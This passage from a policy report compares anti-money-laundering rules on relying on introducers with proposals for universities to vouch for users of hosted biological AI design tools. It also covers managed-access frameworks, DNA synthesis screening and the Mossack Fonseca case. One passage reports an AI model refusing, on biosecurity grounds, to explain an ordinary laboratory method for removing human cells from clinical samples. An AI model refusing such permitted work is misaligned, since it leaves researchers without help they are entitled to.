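| UK regulations of 2007 and 2017 | Supervised firms and professionals; since 2017, generally none in high-risk countries | The relying firm, unless it took all reasonable steps |
| EU Regulation 2024/1624, from July 2027 | Supervised obliged entities, generally none in high-risk countries | The relying firm |
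| US bank identification rule | Federally regulated financial firms with a programme duty, under contract | The relying bank, only if it missed a condition |
| SEC staff letters, since 2004 | Registered investment advisers, under contract | As for US banks, while the staff's position lasts |

### Compliance officer or introducer

Feldman and colleagues use a different banking term for the university's role in their scheme. They write that, in checking the researcher, "the institution functions as the compliance officer".

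A compliance officer makes similar checks, but as an employee of the bank. She applies the bank's policies, can see its accounts and reports to its management, and the bank is responsible for her mistakes. A university's research office has no such relationship with the host. The university hired the protein designer for its own reasons, probably before it had heard of the host. It checks her under its own hiring and biosafety procedures, and the host cannot instruct the people who carry them out. The university is therefore an introducer on every point in FATF's interpretive note.

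Feldman and colleagues may mean only that the university does the same job as a compliance officer, which is a fair description of its tasks. But the banking rules mostly don't support their further claim that institutions which vouch for researchers implicitly accept responsibility for the vetting. If the university were the host's compliance officer, the host would remain responsible. If the university is an introducer, the host would still be responsible under the FATF, UK and EU rules. Only the American rule would release the host, and one of its conditions is that the university have a regulator.

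Some of the arrangements in the proposal are not introductions, because the institution may not already know the person it vouches for. An independent researcher, for example, may ask a university she has never dealt with to sponsor her. FATF might allow this, since it says only that a third party will "usually" have an existing relationship with the customer, but the American rule requires the two institutions to share the customer. The fee-charging vetting body in the paper's later version would deal with applicants only to check them. If it followed the host's instructions, it would be a contractor, and the host would be responsible for its work under all the rules in the table's first four rows.

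### The four conditions and a protein designer

Suppose a university vouches for a protein designer who wants to use a hosted model to make proteins that neutralise cobra venom.

To meet condition (a), the host would need the university's approval and the information behind it: the designer's name and post, who directs and pays for her work, and a project description specific enough for a reviewer to see that a binder for a cobra toxin belongs to the project and a more stable version of the toxin does not. A contract and a decent form can achieve this. The likely objection is commercial, because some hosts are companies that design drugs themselves, and a laboratory may not want to send one of them an outline of its unpublished work.

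A contract can also cover condition (b). The university would keep the application, the biosafety committee's approval and a record of which official made the decision, and would send copies when the host asked. The EU's limit of five working days would be sensible here. Privacy law may prevent the university from releasing parts of an employment record, so the designer should consent in advance to the release of whatever the decision depended on. Even if nothing has gone wrong, the host should request a few files each year to test whether the university supplies them promptly, as firms in the British Virgin Islands must do with their introducers.

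A contract can meet only half of condition (c). The university can describe its vetting measures, name the person in charge and certify each year that the measures are in operation, much as an American brokerage does for a bank. But the American rule also requires the brokerage to have a federal regulator, which can inspect it and find out whether the certificate is true. To meet the other half of the condition, the university needs a regulator with the same power, whose responsibilities include checking how the university vouches for users. Inspection of freezers and laboratory permits would not be enough, for the same reason that the dentist's regulator is not.

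The signs of trust that Feldman and colleagues suggest to hosts, such as a biosafety committee or federal research funding, are substitutes for this missing supervision. A university with a working biosafety committee is more likely to have somebody who can recognise a bad application. But the committee belongs to the university, and a funder that audits grant spending may never check the university's vouching records. The most realistic way to satisfy the condition may be to have institutions "monitored", the weakest form of oversight it accepts. FATF allows professional bodies to oversee lawyers and accountants if a public authority oversees the professional body. An association of universities could inspect its members' vouching on similar terms, though a public authority would have to agree to oversee the association.

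To apply condition (d), a host would need to judge which countries supervise their research institutions well. Banks can consult FATF's published lists of countries with weak controls. Hosts have sanctions and export-control lists, but these show which countries and organisations a government distrusts, and a friendly country can have careless universities. The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations, in which visiting experts score a country's health security, are closer to what a host needs because they cover biosafety and biosecurity. But they are voluntary and deal with pathogens and laboratories, so they would provide little information about how a university vets someone who works only at a computer. A host could add a country list to its terms of service now, but much of the list would be guesswork.

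The exception for groups would help in a few cases. A pharmaceutical company that runs a model for its own laboratories in Basel and Boston could use one vetting programme for both, and a public university system could do the same across its campuses. FATF grants the exception only where an authority supervises the whole group, so these organisations would again need the inspector that condition (c) requires.

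### Who would hold the host responsible

Even if a university met all four conditions, the central sentence of Recommendation 17 would have no effect, because nobody supervises the host, the institute that runs the protein-design model. In the exporter's case, the bank answers for the law firm's mistake because an official in Luxembourg can read the file, decide that the bank should have asked about the brother, and fine the bank.

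The contract between host and university cannot fill this gap. It can let one of them sue the other, but the people a misused design might harm have not signed it. It could even reverse the banking rule, if a large host made every university on its list promise to cover any losses. A funder has more leverage. Feldman and colleagues suggest that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health make grants conditional on how universities vet their researchers. In the grants that pay for the tools, the same agencies could also require the host to keep the information behind each account, review its list of institutions every year and answer to the funder for the users it admits. This condition would cover a university laboratory with a public grant and a popular model, but not a company that built its model with investors' money.

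## The rival views, direct checks by the host or no access checks

A host that verified its own users could not blame a university when a check failed. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) describe how such checks might work. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Other specialists doubt that vetting users is worth the trouble. Because so many capable tools are free to download, they would rather focus on the companies that make synthetic DNA.

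### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

Managed access means allowing only users who meet set criteria to use a tool, with stricter criteria for riskier tools. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels, based mainly on how much a tool could help someone design a harmful agent. A tool may move up a level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

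The criteria also depend on how people access the tool. Once a user downloads a tool, the host no longer controls it, and the user can remove any built-in safeguards. The framework therefore treats hosted use of a tool the same way as downloading a tool one risk level lower.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
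| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy and is unlikely to work for others | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

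Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, except that Arc has since tested some of the model's designs in the laboratory, which might justify a higher level. Carter and Butchello would prefer developers to choose the level with biosecurity experts, but they accept that many developers have no access to them. A developer who decides without such experts and wants many users has a reason to choose a low level, just as a university has a reason to approve its own staff. If the host checks users directly, the university's interest no longer affects the decision, but the host's still does.

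### What the host would check

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate if they pass an automatic check of an email address or phone number and show some affiliation with an institution or group that has a proper interest in biological tools. An institutional email address or membership of a relevant group helps, and the host can also accept a reasonable explanation.

Where users also need a reason for access, the host checks their identity more strictly, for example by video call or with a government document. It also looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks, an ORCID record (a researcher's public identifier) or an employer that does relevant work. Here too, a good explanation can make up for missing evidence.

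The host examines the project itself only in the strictest category. It might ask for grant documents, ask for evidence that an institution supports or oversees the work, or call a colleague who knows the plans. In the framework's table, this category applies only to people who want to download a level 4 model. A user of the hosted version would need no institutional backing for a project at any level, whereas Feldman and colleagues would have every applicant come through an institution.

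A careless university would do less damage under this arrangement, because the host makes the decision and treats the university's word as one signal among several. But the host loses the university's closer knowledge of its staff. A publication list shows that someone is a virologist, but not whether the project she describes exists. A genuine virologist with bad intentions would pass nearly all of these checks.

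Many developers could not run the checks alone, so Carter and Butchello also propose shared platforms that would host tools or manage downloads. In banking terms, a platform that applied a developer's rules would be a contractor. A platform that wrote the rules itself would be closer to a host and should be responsible for its decisions.

Some platforms could serve a community with a common funder or research goal, and treat membership or sponsorship within it as evidence that a user is legitimate. Carter and Butchello think this would suit the riskier tools particularly well. But the platform would still rely on a third party, because it would be accepting the community's judgement of its own members.

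### Schemes already in use or under construction

Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through a hosted interface. Users have to show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation to download the weights. Excluding companies probably protects a commercial product as well as the public, but the arrangement has the two-part structure that Carter and Butchello recommend.

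Misuse was the main concern when Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) released material from a Microsoft study. The study had tested whether DNA companies' screening could recognise sequences that AI tools had disguised. The team decided that some of its data and software could help people get past the screening, so it arranged tiered access to them. Carter and Butchello also describe an unnamed small organisation with similar material. It was considering asking applicants about their identity, ties to the life sciences and reason for the request, and having them sign an agreement on how they would use the material.

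The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building a larger scheme called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. It is meant to bring together data and AI tools for every stage from spotting a pathogen to submitting a vaccine to regulators. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter verification for riskier capabilities. Those who need the full range will also sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. The scheme has no results yet because technical development has just begun.

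AI companies have also started to choose who can use their biology models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* extended access to eligible academic laboratories, with one person applying on behalf of the group. A laboratory applies, as it might under a vouching scheme, but OpenAI decides which laboratories are eligible.

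### Controls on training data

Access rules can begin earlier, with the data that developers use to train a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, ranked by danger. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and is unrestricted. Level 1 covers general sequence and structure data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4, the highest, covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The restrictions would apply to newly created data, since nobody can recall what is already public.

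The proposal assumes that a model needs a given kind of data to acquire the matching ability. Bloomfield and colleagues cite some early support for this, including Evo 2's poor results on viruses and those of another model, ESM3, which did worse on viral tasks when its developers left viral data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If such models become common, the levels would need revision.

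For the most sensitive data, they suggest trusted research environments, the kind of secure computing system already used for health records. Approved researchers run their code inside the system and can take out only results that have been checked. The weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data would also have to stay inside, so people could use the model only where it was hosted.

These controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic's post, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew it would cause a pandemic. Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but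 somebody would first have to decide that the outbreak was significant. In January 2020, that decision could easily have taken long enough to delay urgent research.

### Money, staff and unequal access

The smaller organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about cloud-computing bills, legal fees for licences and the staff time needed to verify each user. Even a simple registration page can be hard to maintain in a university laboratory if the person who built it leaves after two years. US national laboratories, which have their own computers, lawyers and vetting procedures, were confident that they could manage. But some foreign scientists might not want to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee added that some researchers may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

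DNA synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, have more experience checking customers directly. According to Carter and Butchello, good practice for a harmless order is to confirm that the customer has an institutional affiliation. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies look further into the customer's identity and scientific work. They often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks go beyond even the strictest in the NTI framework. They include a form of vouching, but the company still decides whether to ship.

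*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, cites a study in which checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at equal or better accuracy. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would add roughly 7 to 20 per cent and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. Verifying a design tool's users may cost more, because a host that wants to know whether a project is genuine has to read about it.

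Cheap checks may also be unfair. Carter and Butchello found widespread concern that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over people at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. A plant virologist at a two-year-old institute in Kumasi might write from a Gmail address, have one publication and hold a grant from a funder the host has never heard of. This is ordinary for a new institute, but her application would look weak beside one from Zurich. Someone could probably settle the matter by phone in twenty minutes. For this reason, one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to make such decisions, but that would use up much of the saving.

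Institutional vouching could be harder on her. If her institute is not on the host's list, she has to find a sponsor, while a host that checks users directly can at least hear her explanation. A researcher with no employer faces the same problem, but might qualify under the NTI framework through membership of a relevant group. Carter and Olsen report that participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi, held by CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office, wanted a further protection. They asked that decisions about trusted users take account of local context, under representative and transparent governance.

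Hosting can also widen access. A downloaded model is of little use to a laboratory that has neither the computers to run it nor anyone who can make the code work. Such a laboratory may find a web page with a modest identity check easier to use than a free download.

### The case that access checks come too late

A researcher refused by one model can often get an answer from another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a biologist's blog post on bede.im, describes a small test with general-purpose models. The biologist and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked how a laboratory method for removing human cells from clinical samples works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick gave two of them 85 per cent, against 75 per cent for the older Claude Opus 5. One question and one judge are too few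 to rank the models, but the biologists still got explanations of the method despite the refusal, and the whole comparison cost $4.59.

Access to biological design tools is even more open. The *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) summarise its findings in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Of those 57 tools, 82.5 per cent had at least one open component. Among the tools in the highest risk category, 61.5 per cent were fully open. The index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers were generally not restricting access to the riskier ones.

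The 61.5 per cent represents eight of the 13 tools that RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts in that top category. In a newer presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) counts 1,131 tools but still reports detailed assessments of 57, with over 60 per cent of the riskiest open. RAND is building an observatory that will update the assessments continuously.

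*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described a dataset of more than 360 biological models compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Fewer than 3 per cent had any safeguard, even counting filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. Many biological models pose little risk and need no safeguard, and Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tended to have more protection. The eight open tools at the top of the risk index are more worrying than the low overall share of models with safeguards.

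Filtering the training data offers only limited protection, because users can train an open model further. Inglesby and Hanke suspected that others could partly undo the exclusion of viruses from Evo 2's training data. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have since done so, restoring a modest ability with viruses that infect humans.

Even if a tool stays hosted, others may build similar ones, since design tools are often cheap to build and, as Zakaria notes, developers can train many of them on public data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, warns that advanced AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

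### Why scientists object to closed tools

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium in the United States, makes the fullest argument against access checks for existing tools. Rivera's main objection is that nobody has specified the threat. Until security experts identify which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, developers cannot know which tools to restrict or whom to keep out. Developers may also lack the expertise to judge which applicants are trustworthy. A protein designer asked to vet strangers might well favor those from famous universities, which would make existing unfairness worse.

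Restrictions also hinder ordinary scientific work. Researchers often need a model's weights to adapt it to their own problem, and its code to combine it with other software. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code, a group of scientists protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. Users of the hosted version could make only ten submissions a day. The scientists also predicted that other groups would waste time and money rebuilding the model, as had happened when researchers reproduced AlphaFold2 as OpenFold.

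Openness also helps academic careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the University of Virginia academic who wrote the post on COVID-19 welcomes the NTI framework but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. The author sits on promotion committees, which took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement and would mostly give no credit for a managed release. A laboratory that restricts its tool would therefore pay hosting costs for years and get less recognition.

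These are strong objections to restricting a tool without a clear reason. They apply less well to the few tools whose dangers experts can describe, and the NTI framework leaves the lowest-risk tools completely open. Part of Rivera's case is also dated. The paper notes that finding a working design may take extensive laboratory testing, and predicts that better tools will reduce the amount needed in the near to medium term. Biohub's high laboratory hit rates for compact protein binders suggest that this has already happened for some kinds of design.

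### Effort at DNA synthesis

Turning a design into something physical usually requires synthetic DNA. Researchers writing for IFP and their partners compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points where a control might stop an attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. An order reveals the sequence and the customer. Only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA, roughly 70 per cent of them in China, the United States and the European Union. By contrast, the design tools in the risk index came from 76 countries.

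The authors work at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy that funds DNA screening and so has a stake in the argument. But Sentinel Bio also funded Carter and Butchello's report and Epoch's dataset. IFP recommends controls on biological AI models as a further layer, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first.

Screening at DNA companies is still unreliable. For a 2025 study, Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed test orders to see what companies would ship. According to IFP, the results suggested that many companies sent potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Experts fiercely disputed the study's methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests support its general conclusion. IFP's authors worked on one of these tests and have reviewed evidence from two more. They also received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

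The companies have little financial reason to do better. Screening costs them money but the benefit goes to the public, so a firm that checks its customers can lose business to one that doesn't. A host that vets its users may likewise lose them to a competing tool without access checks.

Governments have relied largely on voluntary screening, though the 2024 US framework required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. At least one German company bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants, which suggests that funders have power over suppliers. But the framework let companies certify their own screening, and later tests found that some screened badly. Universities that certified their own vetting could fail in the same way.

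An executive order in May 2025 required the White House science office to revise or replace the framework, but no new version had appeared by June 2026, when IFP published its account. By then, a bipartisan screening bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, was before Congress. The EU's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, also contained screening provisions. Britain had called mandatory screening a priority and New Zealand had introduced legislation, but IFP knew of no mandate in operation.

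Even a good law would leave gaps. Benchtop machines let laboratories print DNA themselves. Buyers can also join short fragments together, and up to five times as many companies sell these fragments as sell whole genes. Rivera also wants stronger screening but warns against making it the only checkpoint, because it comes so late in the process. RAND takes a similar view in an August 2026 report. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report recommends nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and controlling materials.

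### Whether new tools can still be hosted

IFP also modelled an attacker who tries one DNA company after another. Screening by a few companies barely reduced the risk, but the risk fell quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of them screened, provided the attacker could not easily tell which ones did. Judged by this model, access checks for today's design tools look weak, because eight of the 13 riskiest tools are fully open and anyone can find out which.

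The comparison is weak because one company's copy of a gene is much like another's, while a new design tool may do something that no older tool can. An attacker who needs that ability can't get it by downloading an older model for free. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 advanced tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment. At that pace, the tools that matter most in two years may not exist yet, and their developers can still choose to host them.

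Rivera accepts this. Rivera opposes managed access for most current tools, but expects riskier ones before long and wants the US Department of Energy's national laboratories to be ready to host them. Users would go through identity checks that considered their institution and stated purpose. Public hosting would also answer the objection about cost, since a university group would no longer have to pay for the computers or vet strangers itself.

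How much hosting achieves depends on how long the hosted tool stays ahead of open imitations. Other groups may soon reproduce a tool trained on public data, as AlphaFold2 was, but a tool built on new laboratory measurements is harder to copy. Yassif, writing for NTI in early 2026, argues that most of the data needed for future biological models has yet to be generated, so controls on new data could still work without removing anything from the internet. Hosting therefore makes most sense for a tool trained on pathogen data that outsiders cannot get, provided that the data stays protected. If anyone could rebuild a tool in a few months, vetting its users would mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

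Somebody still has to vet the users of the tools worth hosting, and IFP suggests sharing the work. A central body would verify a researcher once, and she could then use its credential with several DNA companies and AI platforms. This would save money and might reveal suspicious behaviour that no single company could see. But each company that accepted the credential would be relying on the body that issued it, so one careless approval would give a user access to all of them.

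## When introducers were weakly supervised, company formation in the British Virgin Islands

Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama City, sold companies to people it rarely dealt with directly. It had incorporated 52 per cent of its 240,000 shell companies in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a British territory in the Caribbean, according to *Fresh Panama Papers leak shows why good compliance is essential* (Hamblin, 2018). A shell company has no business of its own and usually exists to hold an asset such as a flat, a yacht or a bank account. Owning one is legal, but if nobody can find out who the owner is, the company can also be used to hide bribes.

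The firm left much of the checking of these owners to introducers. Two leaks of its files show what became of those checks.

### How an order reached the firm

Orders for companies came from banks, lawyers, accountants and wealth advisers. A surgeon in Antwerp who wanted a company to hold a holiday flat, for example, might ask her adviser in Geneva, who would order one from Mossack Fonseca. The firm would register the company in the BVI and bill the adviser each year. The territory's code of practice let the firm accept the adviser's written introduction and leave the surgeon's papers with him, but the firm had to make sure that he had identified her and verified who she was.

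The firm learns only what the adviser chooses to pass on. If the surgeon sells the company to her brother-in-law, or the adviser retires and his successor throws out old files, the firm may not hear of it.

Mossack Fonseca made this worse by the way it defined a client. Its lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, told reporters in 2018 that the firm's clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants who ordered companies, not the people they ordered them for. Under that definition, a firm could know its client without knowing who owned the company. *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, also reports her claim that the firm "always" knew what it had to know about owners.

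The firm had made a related argument in a March 2016 letter quoted by Hamblin. It wrote that many of its clients came through reputable law firms and banks that were themselves bound by identity rules. That may have been true, but a legal duty to check customers does not show that the law firms and banks actually checked them.

### The search for the owners

On 9 March 2016, Mossack Fonseca discovered that someone had copied 11.5 million of its documents. In April, ICIJ and its media partners began publishing stories from them as the Panama Papers. A second leak, in 2018, contained the firm's emails and records from early 2016 to the end of 2017, when its staff were trying to find out who owned the companies on its books.

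Two months after discovering the breach, the firm still could not identify the owners of more than 70 per cent of its 28,500 active companies in the BVI. The same was true of 75 per cent of its 10,500 companies in Panama, which brought the total to roughly 28,000.

The emails show how introducers responded when staff asked for the missing papers. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of the firm's companies, replied in March 2017 that a client had disappeared. A Florida lawyer complained that the firm kept asking for more documents, sometimes a day after its last request, and made him look like an amateur. According to the firm's internal emails, an accountant in Uruguay rejected a suggestion that he handwrite and backdate a document to make it seem that the firm had known a company's owner from the start, because he thought a handwriting expert would easily expose it. After the BVI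 authorities asked who owned the company of Petro Poroshenko, then president of Ukraine, his aides sent an electricity bill to prove his identity.

These figures count the owners whom Mossack Fonseca could not name. They don't show how many owners the introducers had failed to check, and some introducers may have kept excellent files in Geneva or Montevideo. But under FATF's Recommendation 17, the firm should have had the names from the beginning, even if the introducers kept the passport copies.

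Nobody involved had much reason to check the records sooner. Introducers brought repeat business and were annoyed by requests for old papers. They could also move to other company-formation firms in Guernsey, Cyprus and the BVI itself, as many did after the leak. An inspector in the BVI could not easily reach the records, which were held abroad. An introducer's home regulator, if it had one, probably had more pressing concerns than a Caribbean company's file. The arrangement therefore depended on records that nobody had tried to retrieve, and the scramble to find them in 2016 was in effect the first large test of whether they existed.

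The firm had the same trouble in the Seychelles. In April 2016, the regulator there asked who owned some of the 5,379 active companies the firm had incorporated in the country. Josette Roquebert, a senior director, wrote to colleagues that relying on certain third parties to vouch for clients was "a gray area" and might breach Seychelles law. An audit months later found that the local office had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations and did not regularly monitor its high-risk, politically connected clients.

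A host that accepted one-line approvals from universities could end up in a similar position. If the official who signed for a user had left, the research office might have nothing to send.

### The fine of November 2016

The BVI Financial Services Commission, the territory's regulator, spent six months investigating Mossack Fonseca's local operation. It inspected the office and appointed an officer to monitor the business. In November 2016 it imposed a penalty of $440,000, the largest in its history, for eight breaches.

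Hamblin (2016), in *BVI levies largest ever fine on Mossack Fonseca*, lists Mossack Fonseca's breaches by section. The firm had no effective written system of internal controls and had not assessed each customer's risk. It had not carried out customer due diligence, made the extra checks required for riskier customers, kept its information up to date, or maintained identity records. Its compliance officer had not performed the duties of the role. The breach most directly concerning reliance was of section 31 of the code of practice, because the firm had not ensured that anyone identified and verified the customers whom third parties introduced in writing.

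The record fine was Mossack Fonseca's fourth penalty from the regulator since 2012, according to ICIJ's *BVI Hits Mossack Fonseca With Largest Fine Ever After Panama Papers Investigation*. An earlier penalty of $31,500 came a week after the Panama Papers appeared. The previous record fines had gone to two other company-formation firms. Commonwealth Trust Limited paid $100,000 in 2013 and $335,000 in 2014, and Portcullis TrustNet paid $205,500 in 2013. Both had been at the centre of an earlier leak that ICIJ published in 2013.

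Orlando Smith, the territory's premier, said the fine showed the Commission's conviction and thoroughness. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, called it "too little, too late" and pointed out that the regulator had needed a leak to learn what was happening in its own territory. The record supports the critics, since all of the largest fines followed leaks to journalists and the $440,000 fine comes to about $15 for each of the firm's active companies in the BVI.

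The penalty fell on the firm that relied on the introducers, as FATF's rule says it should. But the rule had not made the firm careful beforehand. A relying party that expects inspectors not to check its files on introduced clients can treat responsibility for them as a remote risk, and in this case the penalty was modest even after a worldwide scandal. The publicity did far more damage. Banks began refusing payments to the firm, introducers left, and it closed in 2018.

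### What the regulator now requires

The BVI Financial Services Commission and the territory's Financial Investigation Agency have since issued detailed guidance on how a firm should deal with introducers. *Mitigating Risks with Introduced Business Relationships* covers the relationship from the first inquiry to the end.

Before relying on the adviser in Geneva, the BVI firm must investigate him and any directors and owners of his business, and confirm that someone supervises his compliance with anti-money-laundering rules. It obtains his written procedures and checks sample files to see whether he follows them. It also considers where he works, because some introducers have refused to hand over files, saying their country's privacy law forbids it. The firm must turn down an introduction if such limits would stop the territory from meeting its duties to foreign authorities. Senior managers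 must approve each introducer.

The introducer must have checked the customer himself. If the adviser had accepted the surgeon from an accountant in Antwerp and relied on the accountant's file, the BVI firm could not rely on the adviser. Each additional link in the chain would put another person between the firm and whoever had seen the customer. A university would create such a chain if it vouched for a visiting scholar because her home university had sent a letter.

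The firm and the introducer then sign an agreement, which can run for up to five years or for as long as the introduced customer's relationship lasts, whichever is longer. It must stay in force for at least five years after the parties separate, so that the firm can still obtain the records. The firm must revise it sooner if the law or the introducer's risk changes.

As under FATF's rule, the introducer may hold the documents but must supply them without delay, which the Commission says ordinarily means within 24 hours. Many of Mossack Fonseca's introducers would have missed this deadline by more than a year. An introducer who cannot meet it needs a fresh assessment, and the firm's board or senior managers must decide what to do, including whether to end the relationship.

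Firms do not have to wait for a crisis to find out. They must test each introducer at least once every three years, and the Commission expects more frequent tests of risky ones, such as once a year. The firm writes a report that gives:

- the introducer's name and the date of the test;
- the percentage of introduced customers whose files the firm requested;
- the information it asked for, and the results;
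- any action that should follow.

The Commission can ask for a copy at any time. But its guidance sets no minimum percentage, so a firm could request three easy files out of three hundred and still have a report to show.

Under the rules, if the adviser stops acting for the surgeon, she becomes a direct customer of the BVI firm, which must carry out full due diligence on her and reassess her risk. The firm asks the adviser for his file and his reason for ending the relationship, then considers whether to keep her as a customer and whether to report a suspicion to the authorities. If the firm and the adviser end their own relationship instead, all the customers he introduced become direct customers. The firm must notify its supervisor if the adviser cannot or will not hand over their information.

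This closes a gap, since customers would otherwise remain on the books unmonitored. It also makes a bad introducer harder to drop. A firm that ended its relationship with someone like Didi would have to carry out full checks on up to 80 companies at once, so it might give her another chance instead. A host would face the same problem if it removed a university with two hundred users from its list, although it could suspend their accounts while it checked them.

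### Whether firms follow the rules

The Commission reports that almost 30 per cent of the territory's trust and company service providers, the firms that form and administer companies, still use introducers in some way. Some get all of their business through introductions.

Assessors from the International Monetary Fund found even heavier use of introducers among the firms they interviewed in March 2023. All of these firms relied on introducers, who supplied between 28 and 75 per cent of their clients. The larger firms each worked with up to 100 introducers, some in the same corporate group and others unconnected to it. Both sets of figures can be right, because the assessors met firms that together held a large share of the market, while the Commission gave small and large firms equal weight.

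The assessors' report, published in February 2024, found that most firms had not shown that they controlled the risk. They checked whether an introducer was subject to identity and record-keeping rules but did not show that they had made sure the introducer followed them, which was Mossack Fonseca's mistake. All the firms took on more than 90 per cent of their customers without meeting them, often through introducers, and in many cases they met the introducer instead.

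The firms that relied least on introducers were also more careful. A few had dropped some introducers after finding deficiencies, and said they always asked the rest for the documents. The firms that relied on introducers most said they did not need to verify anything independently because they were confident that the introducer had done the work. Some took comfort from the introducer being in a country that FATF had not publicly listed as deficient, which worried the assessors.

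Customers' details also go out of date. Most firms expected the introducer to tell them if a company changed hands, and did not systematically check whether the introducer was updating its files. The surgeon's brother-in-law could therefore own the company for years before the BVI firm learned his name.

Supervision was weak as well. The assessors found that the Commission inspected few company-formation firms and that these inspections did not properly cover the risks of introduced business. Most of its penalties were too small or ineffective to deter anyone. The Commission disagreed with the findings on introducers and said it had seen significant improvements over several years. The assessors accepted that a few firms had improved but stood by what most firms had said in interviews. They rated the territory's preventive measures "low", partly because of failings unrelated to introducers,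 such as those of investment and virtual-asset businesses.

The evaluation contributed to FATF's decision on 13 June 2025 to put the territory on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The BVI Beacon reported that this was the BVI's first time on the list. The territory's formal compliance has since improved rapidly, and FATF's *British Virgin Islands' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2025) records ratings of compliant or largely compliant on all 40 Recommendations. FATF's regional body nevertheless kept the BVI under enhanced follow-up because of its effectiveness ratings. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said in The BVI Beacon's *Govt touts grey list progress* that the territory had fixed its technical standards and that the test would be how it used them.

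That proof is still incomplete. The Commission began a round of inspections that included company-formation firms, according to Investment International's *British Virgin Islands kick starts action plan with lawyer TCSP inspections*. But in June 2026, FATF was still calling on the territory to supervise those firms better, make accurate ownership information available to the authorities and punish breaches (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026).

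In October, Lorna Smith, the junior minister for financial services, said in Virgin Islands News Online's *'We're in a very good place'* that she expected the territory to leave the list within the agreed two years, which would mean by the middle of 2027. The government had reported that more than 92 per cent of the actions in its plan were complete or ahead of schedule. At the end of that month, FATF removed four countries from the list, but not the BVI (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

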